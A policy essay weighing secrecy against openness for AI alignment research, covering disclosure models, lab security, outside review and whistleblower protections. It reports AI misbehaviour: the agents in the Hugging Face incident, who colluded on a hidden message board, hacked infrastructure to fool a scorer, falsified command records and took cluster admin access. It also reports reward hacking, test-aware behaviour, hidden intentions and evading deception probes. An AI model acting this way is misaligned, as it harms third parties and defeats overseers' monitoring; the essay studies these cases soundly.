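Soldiers traditionally advise secrecy ("loose lips sink ships"), while programmers advise against relying on it ("there is no security through obscurity"). In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft, the law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each is right.

His example is a pit covered with leaves. It may well catch the first burglar, but not the next one if the first survives and tells his friends where it is. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get only one try, learn little from it and can't pass on what they learn. Attacks on computers are usually the opposite. Hackers can probe the same program thousands of times with little effort and then post what they find, so a defender has to assume that they will discover hidden defenses.

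A hidden camera is an exception because a burglar can walk past it every night without learning that it exists. Its owner therefore gains from keeping it secret no matter how many burglars come. Swire thought this justified secrecy about surveillance, though he favored openness about firewalls and encryption. He also pointed out that the owner of a pit can move it every night, which makes old maps of its location useless.

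In 2004 Swire turned these ideas into a simple model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes. He asked how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The owner should publish if disclosure mainly helps defenders and keep quiet if it mainly helps attackers. If it helps both a great deal, the owner can share the information with selected defenders. If it helps neither, the information is probably public already. As Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) noted, the model rates these effects only as high or low, without numbers, so two people can accept it and still disagree about a particular case.

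Swire concluded that secrecy suits armies because they know who their own people are and can order them to make repairs. It suits defenders much less when they are spread across many organizations and nobody can reach them privately or give them orders. In AI, a chatbot on a classified network has known users and a chain of command, but most of the people who could fix a general fault in language models work for competing companies and universities.

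Swire also considered a classification system for civilian computer security and rejected it. Most of the experts worked outside government, clearances were already slow, and the same software ran all over the world. He expected hiding weaknesses would often leave systems less secure. He made exceptions for a few systems, such as those that authorize the launch of nuclear missiles.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on publishing AI research

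In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but at first withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that withholding it was futile. Other researchers argued for openness by pointing to computer security, where experts commonly publish software flaws once the maker has had time to fix them.

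In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that this comparison is misleading. They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. The attackers who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

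For defenders, it matters whether a fix exists and how hard it is to distribute. Software companies can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

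Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are more like the locks. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and nobody can send out a fix that stops people from recognizing each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

That conclusion doesn't apply directly to alignment. Shevlane and Dafoe were weighing deliberate misuse and left out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress. They discuss accidents only in an appendix, where they say that a key remedy is to fix the technology itself. Most alignment findings concern accidents of this kind. If a model lies about having finished its work, the people who can fix the fault are mostly other developers, so they need to know about it.

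### Four questions to ask of a finding

These two analyses suggest four questions:

- Does the finding reveal a dangerous capability? The danger is greatest when readers could use the details directly and nobody has a good defense.
- Does it expose a weakness that nobody has repaired? If a repair is possible, a delay may be enough.
- Does it make models more capable? A rival might use a method intended for safety to build a stronger system.
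- Does it stop working once models or attackers know about it? A hidden pit does, and so does a test that a model has learned to recognize.

The table applies them to five kinds of finding. The ratings are judgments, and a particular paper could easily be an exception. A held-out behavioral test measures how a model behaves, and its designers keep it out of training data and away from the public.

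| Kind of finding | Dangerous capability? | Unrepaired weakness? | More capable models? | Stops working once known? | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous-capability results | Yes, in the details | Sometimes | Rarely | Partly | Publish the overall result, withhold transcripts and tasks |
| Attacks on safeguards | Indirectly | Yes, until repaired | No | No | Repair first, then publish |
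| Interpretability methods | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only as a monitor in use | Publish the method, withhold details of live monitors |
| Alignment training methods | No | Rarely | Often, to some degree | Rarely | Publish, with review of the hard cases |
| Held-out behavioral tests | No | Sometimes | No | Yes | Withhold the test items, publish the design and results |

The case for secrecy is strongest for hazardous-capability results, but it covers only their details. A national weapons program probably doesn't need a chatbot's instructions for making a virus, and most people couldn't follow them, but groups in between might use them. Defenders gain little from the instructions because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. However, knowing that a model can provide such help lets officials and companies that sell synthetic DNA prepare. If testers had to get past safeguards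 to obtain a result, it may also expose a weakness in those safeguards. The test tasks are also worth withholding, because publishing them would spoil them for future tests.

An attack on a safeguard is dangerous because it gives the attacker whatever the safeguard was blocking. Some evidence from ordinary software supports delaying disclosure. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that disclosing flaws in full, rather than in a more limited way, made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. Security experts Swire interviewed thought that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly, so defenders usually had time to prepare a fix.

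A lab can repair a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The lab might also repair a copy on an isolated military network later than the public version. It would then have to keep an attack secret for longer because of its defense customer, and that delay would be reasonable. Some attacks may work on nearly every language model because of how developers train the models. Such attacks are closer to Blaze's master keys, and a lab might do best to announce the problem without publishing a working example.

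Interpretability methods usually help people examine models rather than hurt anyone. Still, someone with a model's weights could use certain methods to find and weaken its refusals, and a better understanding of models might help people design stronger ones. Monitors need more care, because a developer or attacker who has the probe a lab uses to catch deception can keep adjusting a model until the probe no longer detects anything. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with Grover, a program that could both write fake news articles and detect them. When its designers filtered out the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector had trained on many of them. A lab can keep the probe it uses secret and still publish the method behind it.

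Other labs can also learn from published findings that their own tests are misleading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the model was more likely to misbehave, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It's hard to see how anyone could use that result to attack a system, and any lab that relies on behavioral tests would want to know about it.

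Alignment training methods are mostly safe to publish, and some are hard to guess. Models often learn to cheat on tasks during training, for instance by writing code that passes its tests but doesn't do what was asked. That habit can lead to deception and sabotage elsewhere. CNAS describes research in which developers told a model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it no longer learned to misbehave more generally. Developers also need to know which methods fail. Training a model to stop writing down bad intentions in its reasoning may only teach it to hide them, and a lab that hadn't read this research might try this and think its model had improved. Alignment training methods have a mixed rating on capability because a model that follows instructions better is also more useful, including to a rival.

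Held-out behavioral tests have the clearest need for secrecy, for much the same reason as other benchmarks, but also because a model may behave well only when it recognizes the test. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. Secrecy alone can't solve this, because a model may notice that even an unfamiliar scenario is artificial. Testers also need to make scenarios realistic and replace them often. They can publish scenarios once they stop using them.

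Another argument for secrecy applies to almost any alignment paper. CNAS cites evidence that models can behave worse if their training data includes stories about rogue AI or researchers' discussions of misalignment. But a lab can filter papers out of its training data without hiding them from human readers. Specific weaknesses in a lab's oversight, like those Anthropic left out of its August report, deserve more caution.

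### The case for locking down the labs

The writers who want much tighter security are mainly worried about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, wants to protect model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs that make training more effective. He estimates that stealing the secrets could be worth as much to China as ten times more computing power. Anyone who steals the weights gets the finished model and can remove its safeguards.

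Aschenbrenner's argument is also about safety. If the United States is one or two years ahead, he thinks its labs can slow down to solve alignment problems. If it's only a month or two ahead, he expects a race with no time for caution. On this view, a safety researcher should support secrecy even if it hinders her own work. He accepts that security slows research, but argues that a country is better off moving at 90 percent of its normal speed and keeping its secrets than moving at full speed and losing all of them.

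Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, reach similar conclusions after interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab employees and former intelligence officers. They work at Gladstone AI, a company that studies the national security risks of AI. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Researchers told them that an expert could explain some training breakthroughs in ten minutes, and that a rival could use one to train a model ten times more efficiently. Readers can't check much of this because most of the sources are anonymous and Harris and Harris redacted parts of the text.

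Harris and Harris also argue that nobody can separate security from control. A foreign agent who could alter a lab's training data might plant a hidden trigger that makes the finished model serve another country. Alignment researchers might then wrongly believe they had succeeded. This risk is a strong reason to control who can change the data and the weights, but not a reason to keep alignment research itself secret.

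The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold is a less likely supporter, because he has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does. His War on the Rocks article *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes separate rules for different levels of risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Companies with intermediate-risk models would have to publish safety information but keep weights and new algorithms secret. The government would treat high-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets, and staff would need clearances.

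The case for protecting weights is convincing, and a lab loses nothing scientifically by guarding them well. The case for protecting the most valuable training breakthroughs is also fairly good. But a lab can protect both and still publish how often its model deceives people, or how it found out.

The proposals go further than that. Aschenbrenner would have all research staff, including alignment researchers, work in secure government-style facilities. Arnold's rules for high-risk models could make alignment training a state secret, even if nobody intended that, because it is one of the methods for building a model. His intermediate rules fit the evidence better because they call for keeping weights and algorithms secret but publishing safety information.

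Even so, a safety method is sometimes hard to separate from an algorithmic secret. CNAS points out that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, has become a major source of new abilities and also encourages cheating. A full account of why a model cheats might reveal much about how the lab trains it. A reviewer would have to check such a paper passage by passage, but could probably leave the main finding in.

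### What safety researchers could gain from government

Closer ties with defense agencies could give safety researchers information they can't get elsewhere. Harris and Harris want the government to brief labs regularly on foreign threats, which it often learns about from secret sources. A lab that knew how a foreign agency was trying to tamper with training data could test its own models for that kind of tampering. But anything the researchers wrote using the briefing might have to carry the same classification. Harris and Harris also ask for a way to declassify such information quickly, which would help. Anthropic's nuclear filter, built from a list of warning signs, is an example of how that can work.

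Secure facilities would also help, because testers sometimes need to run a model with its safeguards off or see whether it tries to escape, and an isolated site is the right place for that. CNAS recommends test environments that closely resemble national security systems, partly because models behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Conflict also exposes models to unusual situations where hidden faults are more likely to appear. Little research has examined whether military settings make misbehavior more likely, and a university would struggle to build a realistic copy of a command network.

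The argument about money is probably the best of the three. Labs compete so intensely that they struggle to justify using researchers and computing power on problems that may not hurt sales for years. CNAS expects trust to replace ability as the main limit on military use of AI. An agency might refuse to connect even a very good operations-planning system to live command networks because nobody could be sure what it would do. The military also needs behavior that ordinary alignment training discourages. A model might have to withhold facts from an uncleared user or help deceive an enemy, without becoming deceptive toward its own operators. Few commercial customers would pay for research on this kind of behavior.

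It's less clear that the Pentagon would pay for much safety research. It wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy, as quoted by CNAS, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The Pentagon could change its mind after an accident, but safety researchers shouldn't count on its money yet.

These benefits don't require the government to classify all of the resulting research. A team can run a dangerous test in a locked building and publish a summary, much as biologists do. CNAS wants the National Science Foundation and the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence services to fund basic alignment work. It also wants independent evaluators outside government, and it doesn't argue for secrecy. The federal policy on fundamental research already allows a military-funded project to publish openly.

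Secrecy would also mean fewer people could do the work. One senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading American labs were born abroad. Many would struggle to get clearances. Harris and Harris suggest expanding a program that gives foreign specialists limited access at the national laboratories, but that would probably take years, and some good alignment researchers would go elsewhere.

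### Leaks and rediscovery

A finding also has to stay secret for secrecy to be worth its drawbacks. The philosopher Toby Ord argues from nuclear history that important ideas tend to leak or be rediscovered. The Manhattan Project was one of the most closely guarded efforts in American history, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed detailed information about the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet test, in 1949, used a close copy of the American design. Soviet physicists later worked out how to build a powerful hydrogen bomb, apparently largely on their own.

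Aschenbrenner makes a reasonable case that AI labs can keep breakthroughs secret. Quantitative trading firms keep ideas secret that a rival could learn in an hour's conversation, and he thinks only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough. Even keeping a cheaper way to train models secret for a year could be worth a great deal.

The answer works less well for safety findings. If an alignment method stays secret for a year, other developers release a year's worth of models without it. Secrecy is also better at stopping honest readers than spies. If Harris and Harris are right that China has penetrated every leading lab, a lab that stopped publishing its alignment research would keep it from universities and smaller American companies, while Chinese intelligence might go on reading it. They would fairly reply that labs should fix their security first, but until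 labs do, secrecy would do most of its harm and provide little of its protection.

Shevlane and Dafoe caution that even if the most capable government could find an idea by itself, many weaker groups could not. Publishing an idea can therefore do harm even if China might rediscover it. This matters a lot for instructions that a small group could misuse, but very little for a method of training honest models, which a small group could hardly use without a large model.

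### Sharing alignment methods with rivals

An AI system that escapes its developers' control could do damage far outside the country that built it. If a Chinese lab is going to deploy a powerful model regardless, Americans are safer if the model does what its developers intend. The United States followed similar reasoning when it told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons. Harris and Harris, who want much tighter security, warn that China might build a superintelligent system and lose control of it, and they recommend spying on Chinese alignment research to prepare for that. Publishing American alignment research might make such a loss of control less likely.

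The objection to publishing alignment research is that a rival can use a well-aligned system for more things. For instance, OpenAI's training on human rankings let a small model outdo a far larger one. If CNAS is right that lack of trust will hold back military AI, an American lab that publishes a solution could remove the Chinese army's main obstacle to using it. A weapon that reliably obeys a hostile government may be more dangerous to Americans than one that often fails.

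Whether an alignment method is better kept secret depends largely on whether a rival would deploy its system without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the method the rival has a 50 percent chance of deploying its system, and that a deployed system has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. The overall chance of an escape is then 5 percent. Now suppose that the method cuts the risk for a deployed system to 2 percent but makes the rival confident enough to raise its chance of deploying to 90 percent. The overall chance of an escape falls to 1.8 percent, but the chance that the rival has a working system under its control rises from 45 to about 88 percent.

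In this example, sharing the method reduces accidents unless the rival's chance of deploying without it is below 18 percent. A government that mostly feared accidents would publish, but it might not if it mostly feared the rival's army. The choice is easier when the rival is already rushing to deploy, because the method then makes the rival's system safer without making it much more willing to deploy.

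Alignment findings also differ in how much they help a rival. A warning that a common training method teaches models to hide their intentions makes a careless developer more careful and gives it little help in building a better weapon. A technique that makes a model reliably carry out long military plans is much more valuable to an army. A lab could publish the warning at once and take longer to decide whether to publish the technique.

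Defense contracts may make it harder for a lab to decide on the merits whether to publish a safety method that also makes AI more capable. The Pentagon wants its systems to work better than China's, and it could reasonably ask a supplier to keep such a method secret. People in other countries would share the risk of an accident but have no say in the decision.

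## What is lost when outsiders cannot check the work

When safety research becomes secret, only the lab's own staff and officials and contractors with clearances can keep checking it. The damage depends on what outsiders would have contributed. They might have found a mistake, brought a skill the lab lacked, copied a safeguard into their own models, or asked why a manager had ignored a warning. Defenders of secrecy have an answer in each case, and some of the answers are good.

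### Many reviewers or a few with access

Suppose a safety paper contains a serious flaw, and each reviewer has probability p of finding it, independently of the others. One reviewer misses it with probability 1 − p, so n reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Some invented values give an idea of the sizes:

| Reviewers | Chance that each finds the flaw | Chance that all miss it |
|---|---|---|
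| 10 outsiders | 5% | 60% |
| 100 outsiders | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10 insiders with better access | 20% | 11% |
| The same 10 insiders plus 100 outsiders | 20% and 5% | 0.06% |

Ten insiders do as well here as about 44 outsiders, so a lab with good internal reviewers may lose little if only a handful of outsiders would have read the paper. But a lab that publishes still has its insiders, so the fair comparison is between insiders alone (11 percent) and insiders plus everyone else (0.06 percent).

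The formula overstates how reliably large groups find flaws because it assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Colleagues use the same tools, read the same internal memos and often learned the subject from each other. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the flaw lies in something all the insiders take for granted, so that none of them can see it. Ten insiders then miss it about 38 percent of the time, and a hundred still miss it 30 percent of the time. Adding a hundred outsiders who don't share the assumption to the ten insiders would cut the chance that everyone misses the flaw to about 0.2 percent. Outsiders have shared blind spots too, since most people in the field read the same papers.

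Access can matter more than the number or variety of reviewers. If a flaw is visible only in raw transcripts that outsiders can't see, adding more outsiders won't help find it. Even when outsiders have access, they help only if they actually check. Researchers around the world used a coding benchmark for well over a year before OpenAI's audit found how many of its questions were faulty.

### Six days at OpenAI

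The best recent test of outside review is the investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. Between those dates, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was safe.

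OpenAI then invited in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, questioned nine of its researchers and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. They couldn't run the main model involved, a research prototype that OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

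OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Many of the exercises were impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found each other on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

News reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The investigators found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to generate the answer to any exercise. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they believed it would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

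The correction affects how a lab would try to prevent a repeat. A lab that thought its agents wanted the answers would hide the answers better, while one that knew they wanted to fool the scorer would worry about its transcripts, which safety researchers rely on to find out what a model did. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands, although all the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

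OpenAI's own report covered a longer period and more subjects, including why its monitoring failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company also found evidence that its training may have contributed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis and that it hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But the report quoted almost none of the agents' reasoning, as the blog post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complained, and Forlini noticed that it left out the agents' prompt. The investigators contributed mainly by explaining why the agents behaved as they did.

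They could explain it much better once they had more data. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of an intrusion. They noted the gaps in their draft, and OpenAI gave them a larger set covering the great majority of agents on the message board. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned it was the name of an agent that had organized hundreds of others. Ten more outsiders working from the first set of transcripts might well have made the same mistake.

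The investigation was also not fully independent. Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

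The investigation did not cover some of the most alarming events. Between July 13 and 19, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Platformer notes that this was beyond the outside team's remit and that OpenAI says little about it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry, which would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behavior, could take weeks or months.

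A small private team can do very well on a narrow question if it has good access. A defender of secrecy could fairly say that three people with clearances could have done all this on a classified system. The people who did it worked in private under a confidentiality agreement, without public involvement. METR (2025) had already reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether attackers could make an open-weight model dangerous, and made 17 recommendations under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published text.

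Hugging Face published its own technical account before OpenAI did. Once three accounts were public, readers could compare them and see which week was missing. If the work had been done on a classified network, only people inside the program could have noticed the gap.

### Interpretability claims that outsiders tested

Outsiders can also correct interpretability research if they have a model to work on. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find the pattern behind its Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. This tool breaks a model's activity into many patterns, each of which ideally stands for one idea. In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published *AxBench*, a comparison of ways to detect ideas inside a model and to steer its behavior. They used autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released for its open Gemma models. Simpler methods beat the autoencoders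 at both tasks, and the best way to steer the model was to ask for the behavior in the prompt.

A few months later, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that autoencoders steered models much better when researchers chose the patterns more carefully. Anthropic had been right that such patterns exist and affect behavior. But a company relying on them as the best way to control a model would have wanted to know about both results. Neither team could have done its work without published weights.

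In a more recent case, outside scrutiny began before publication. In July 2026 Anthropic researchers reported that Claude holds a small, changing set of unspoken words for the concepts it is working with. They compared this to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies human consciousness. Two of those neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache, say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the research was still changing in May and June, partly in response to their questions. They also discuss where the comparison with the brain fails and suggest further tests. Anthropic published their commentary alongside one by Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had independently reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model.

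Others were less satisfied. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* argued that the basic method was unfalsifiable. In the online discussion *A global workspace in language models*, readers tried the technique and got strange words that seemed unrelated to the topic. One reader said another had probably looked at the wrong place in the text, but agreed that the result was odd enough to investigate. It isn't clear yet who is right, but Dehaene and Naccache's questions helped improve the paper, and Anthropic's own staff might not have thought of them.

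Some outside work is useful to labs even when it isn't about a particular claim. *Position* (2026), a paper on the need for stronger evidence in misalignment research, includes stress tests for probes meant to detect deception. A probe may be reacting to odd wording rather than to deception, so the tests restate ordinary facts in unusual styles, such as the voice of an alien visiting Earth. The code is public, so a lab can run the tests on a probe it keeps secret.

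### People who couldn't take part

The METR and Redwood team was inside OpenAI nine days after the company learned that its agents were responsible. If the agents had been running on a top-secret system, investigators without clearances would have had to wait much longer. In late 2024, a new Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, according to government figures that excluded the slowest tenth of cases. Officials have since reduced the backlog, so the wait may now be shorter, but it is unlikely to be as short as nine days.

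Many researchers could not get a security clearance. With few exceptions, the US government grants clearances only to citizens. A foreign specialist with a rare skill can sometimes get a limited authorization, but it doesn't cover Top Secret material. Americans can't apply on their own. An agency or a cleared company has to sponsor them for work that requires access. The sponsor is likely to be the organization whose work needs checking, and it has little reason to sponsor its most persistent critics.

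The think tank MacroPolo made the best-known count of AI researchers by origin, based on who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The figures are four years old and cover AI research in general, and some of the people who studied in China have since become American citizens. Even so, they suggest that a citizenship rule would exclude a large share of the field. It would also exclude Dehaene and Naccache, who work in Paris.

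Secrecy is also a problem for academics, who need to publish. A doctoral student can't build a career on a thesis that her examiners aren't allowed to read, and some universities, including Stanford, don't allow classified research on campus. Labs also recruit students and independent researchers who learn by reproducing published work. If less is published, these people will learn less about frontier models, and labs will have fewer good applicants a few years later.

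The reply that most of these people would never have worked on a military system anyway is convincing as long as the classified part stays small. The nuclear laboratories attracted excellent scientists despite the secrecy, there are plenty of American AI researchers, and a lab can clear a small team and leave everyone else on commercial models. But if the classified part grew to include general work on how to align models, the lab would have to move many of its best people off its most important problem or replace them.

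### Safeguards that other labs can't copy

A lab can't adopt a safeguard it has never heard of. The Hugging Face incident is a good example because the weakness was ordinary. The agents' main message board used Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for programmers to download. METR explains that the program isn't designed to hide users' activity from each other. Agents with permission only to install packages could still create folders, and they wrote messages in the folder names. Many companies use Artifactory, and other companies' agents have reportedly improvised message boards too.

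Any developer can now check whether its models tend to break into infrastructure. OpenAI said that tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when models run with ChatGPT's normal settings and instructions. Outsiders can't check that figure on models they don't have, but another lab can easily try the same comparison on its own models. According to CyberScoop, the changes OpenAI has announced include restricting network access during tests, isolating risky projects, alerting staff within 30 minutes, and stopping work automatically if a problem stays unresolved.

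If the incident had happened in a classified facility with no outside victim, an official might have judged that the details exposed a vulnerability in a national security system. Other labs would have kept testing agents with the same gap in their defenses. The cleared lab would have become safer, but the public would have remained about as exposed, since most people deal with the other labs' models.

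Labs could still pass a safeguard to each other privately, through their industry body or a government briefing. This would reach the few companies that build the most capable American models, which is most of what is needed to address the biggest risks. It would probably miss universities, start-ups and nearly all foreign developers. A safeguard shared this way would also get less testing, because a recipient that found a fault in it might not be allowed to warn anyone outside the group.

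Some developers will ignore a published safeguard because it slows their models down or costs too much. The loss from secrecy is therefore greatest for cheap, simple measures, such as isolating a package store, that nearly everyone would adopt once they knew about the problem.

### Zaidi and Dafoe on deliberation

Secrecy can also lead the people in charge to make worse decisions. In a 2021 study, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe examined why plans in the 1940s for international control of atomic energy failed. As Hatz summarizes their argument, secrecy can severely damage an organization's deliberations and undermine the trust that cooperation requires. Zaidi and Dafoe list excessive secrecy among the reasons that support for the plans faded, along with Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics.

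When officials restrict information, fewer people can take part in a decision. Those who do take part may lack facts that a colleague has, and they can't test their views on anyone outside. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. He relied partly on secret surveys of the world's uranium, so few people knew enough to argue with him. Many physicists expected it to take about five years, and it took four.

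Secrecy also keeps a rival government from knowing whether a lab has stopped dangerous work or only stopped talking about it. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, each would want some evidence that the other was complying, and published safety research could provide a little.

Classification restricts who may take part in a discussion, so it can exclude the only person in the building who has seen the fault before. People do sometimes speak more frankly in private, and a safety team may be readier to write "we don't understand why the model did this" in a memo that no journalist will see. But companies already have private discussions without classification. The 1946 decisions about atomic energy also had many other problems, so they are limited evidence for this argument.

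### What a cleared employee may disclose

A researcher with a security clearance may find that her model reports checking files it never opened. If that finding is classified, she can't tell outsiders about it, but she can report it to cleared managers with a need to know, the officials who run the contract, and the Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog.

If the work is for an intelligence agency, a 1998 law gives a researcher a way to take an "urgent concern" to Congress. She first reports it to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't pass it on, she may approach the committees herself, but she must first notify the agency's head and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely. An urgent concern means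 a serious problem, abuse or violation of law, but not a difference of opinion on policy. Officials could describe a dispute over whether a model is reliable enough for its job as either a serious problem or a difference of opinion on policy.

A lab employee's legal protection for reporting a danger depends on the customer. A federal law forbids defense contractors to punish employees for telling Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The Pentagon can order the company to reinstate her with back pay, and if the Pentagon hasn't done so within 210 days, she can sue. The law excludes work for intelligence agencies, where separate rules forbid reprisals but don't let her sue. It's unclear whether the law covers the labs' prototype agreements, which aren't ordinary contracts. An agency can also end her career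 by withdrawing her clearance. Doing so in retaliation is illegal, but courts rarely second-guess decisions about clearances.

Employees with no connection to government work may have less protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that laws for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, while many of the worst AI risks aren't illegal. The paper says it's unclear whether an OpenAI employee who had warned the government about the Hugging Face risk in advance would have been protected. California's law covers safety warnings, but only about catastrophes that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The contractor law has no such threshold, so in this one respect defense work might help a whistleblower.

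The government's own testers could have less protection from retaliation when they report problems. According to Capitol Releases, courts have made retaliation harder to prove for federal employees who report wrongdoing as part of their normal duties. If courts treated reports of a model's dangerous faults the same way, the people hired to find those faults would have weaker protection than a colleague who found them by chance. A bill that Senators Chuck Grassley and Ron Wyden introduced in 2026 would apply the ordinary standard to employees who report wrongdoing as part of their duties.

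### The AI whistleblower bills

Much of the pressure for new legislation comes from a 2024 case. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares because he wouldn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

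Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer; a company that retaliated might have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that the bill has cosponsors from both parties and that 22 groups have endorsed it in a letter to the committee responsible.

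Congress had not passed the whistleblower bill by early November 2026. Grassley tried in late September to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered its best chance. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so if neither version passes by early January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

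A House bill could also affect the state protections. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish safety information and report incidents, but a related measure would override state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that federal rules would supersede frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It isn't clear whether California's whistleblower provision would remain in force.

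The Grassley bill would help more with company secrets than with government ones. Many AI employees stay silent because of agreements with their employer, which the bill addresses. But a rule against firing a whistleblower doesn't by itself authorize her to disclose classified information, so a lab's cleared staff would still need to use the official channels.

### Oversight behind closed doors

The main reply to concerns about accountability is that government overseers and internal critics can still check secret work. Inspectors general have clearances and can demand documents. Congressional committees can hold closed hearings, subpoena companies and cut budgets. Critics inside a program can push for changes without going public, as the weapon-safety engineers at Sandia did.

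Secret oversight can be thorough. Between 2009 and 2014, staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records on the agency's interrogation program and wrote a report of over 6,700 pages. They concluded that the CIA had misled Congress and the White House about the program's results. But CIA employees improperly searched computers used by the committee, and the public has seen only a summary of about 500 pages. The CIA's own inspector general had criticized the program in a secret report in 2004, but the agency continued it for several more years.

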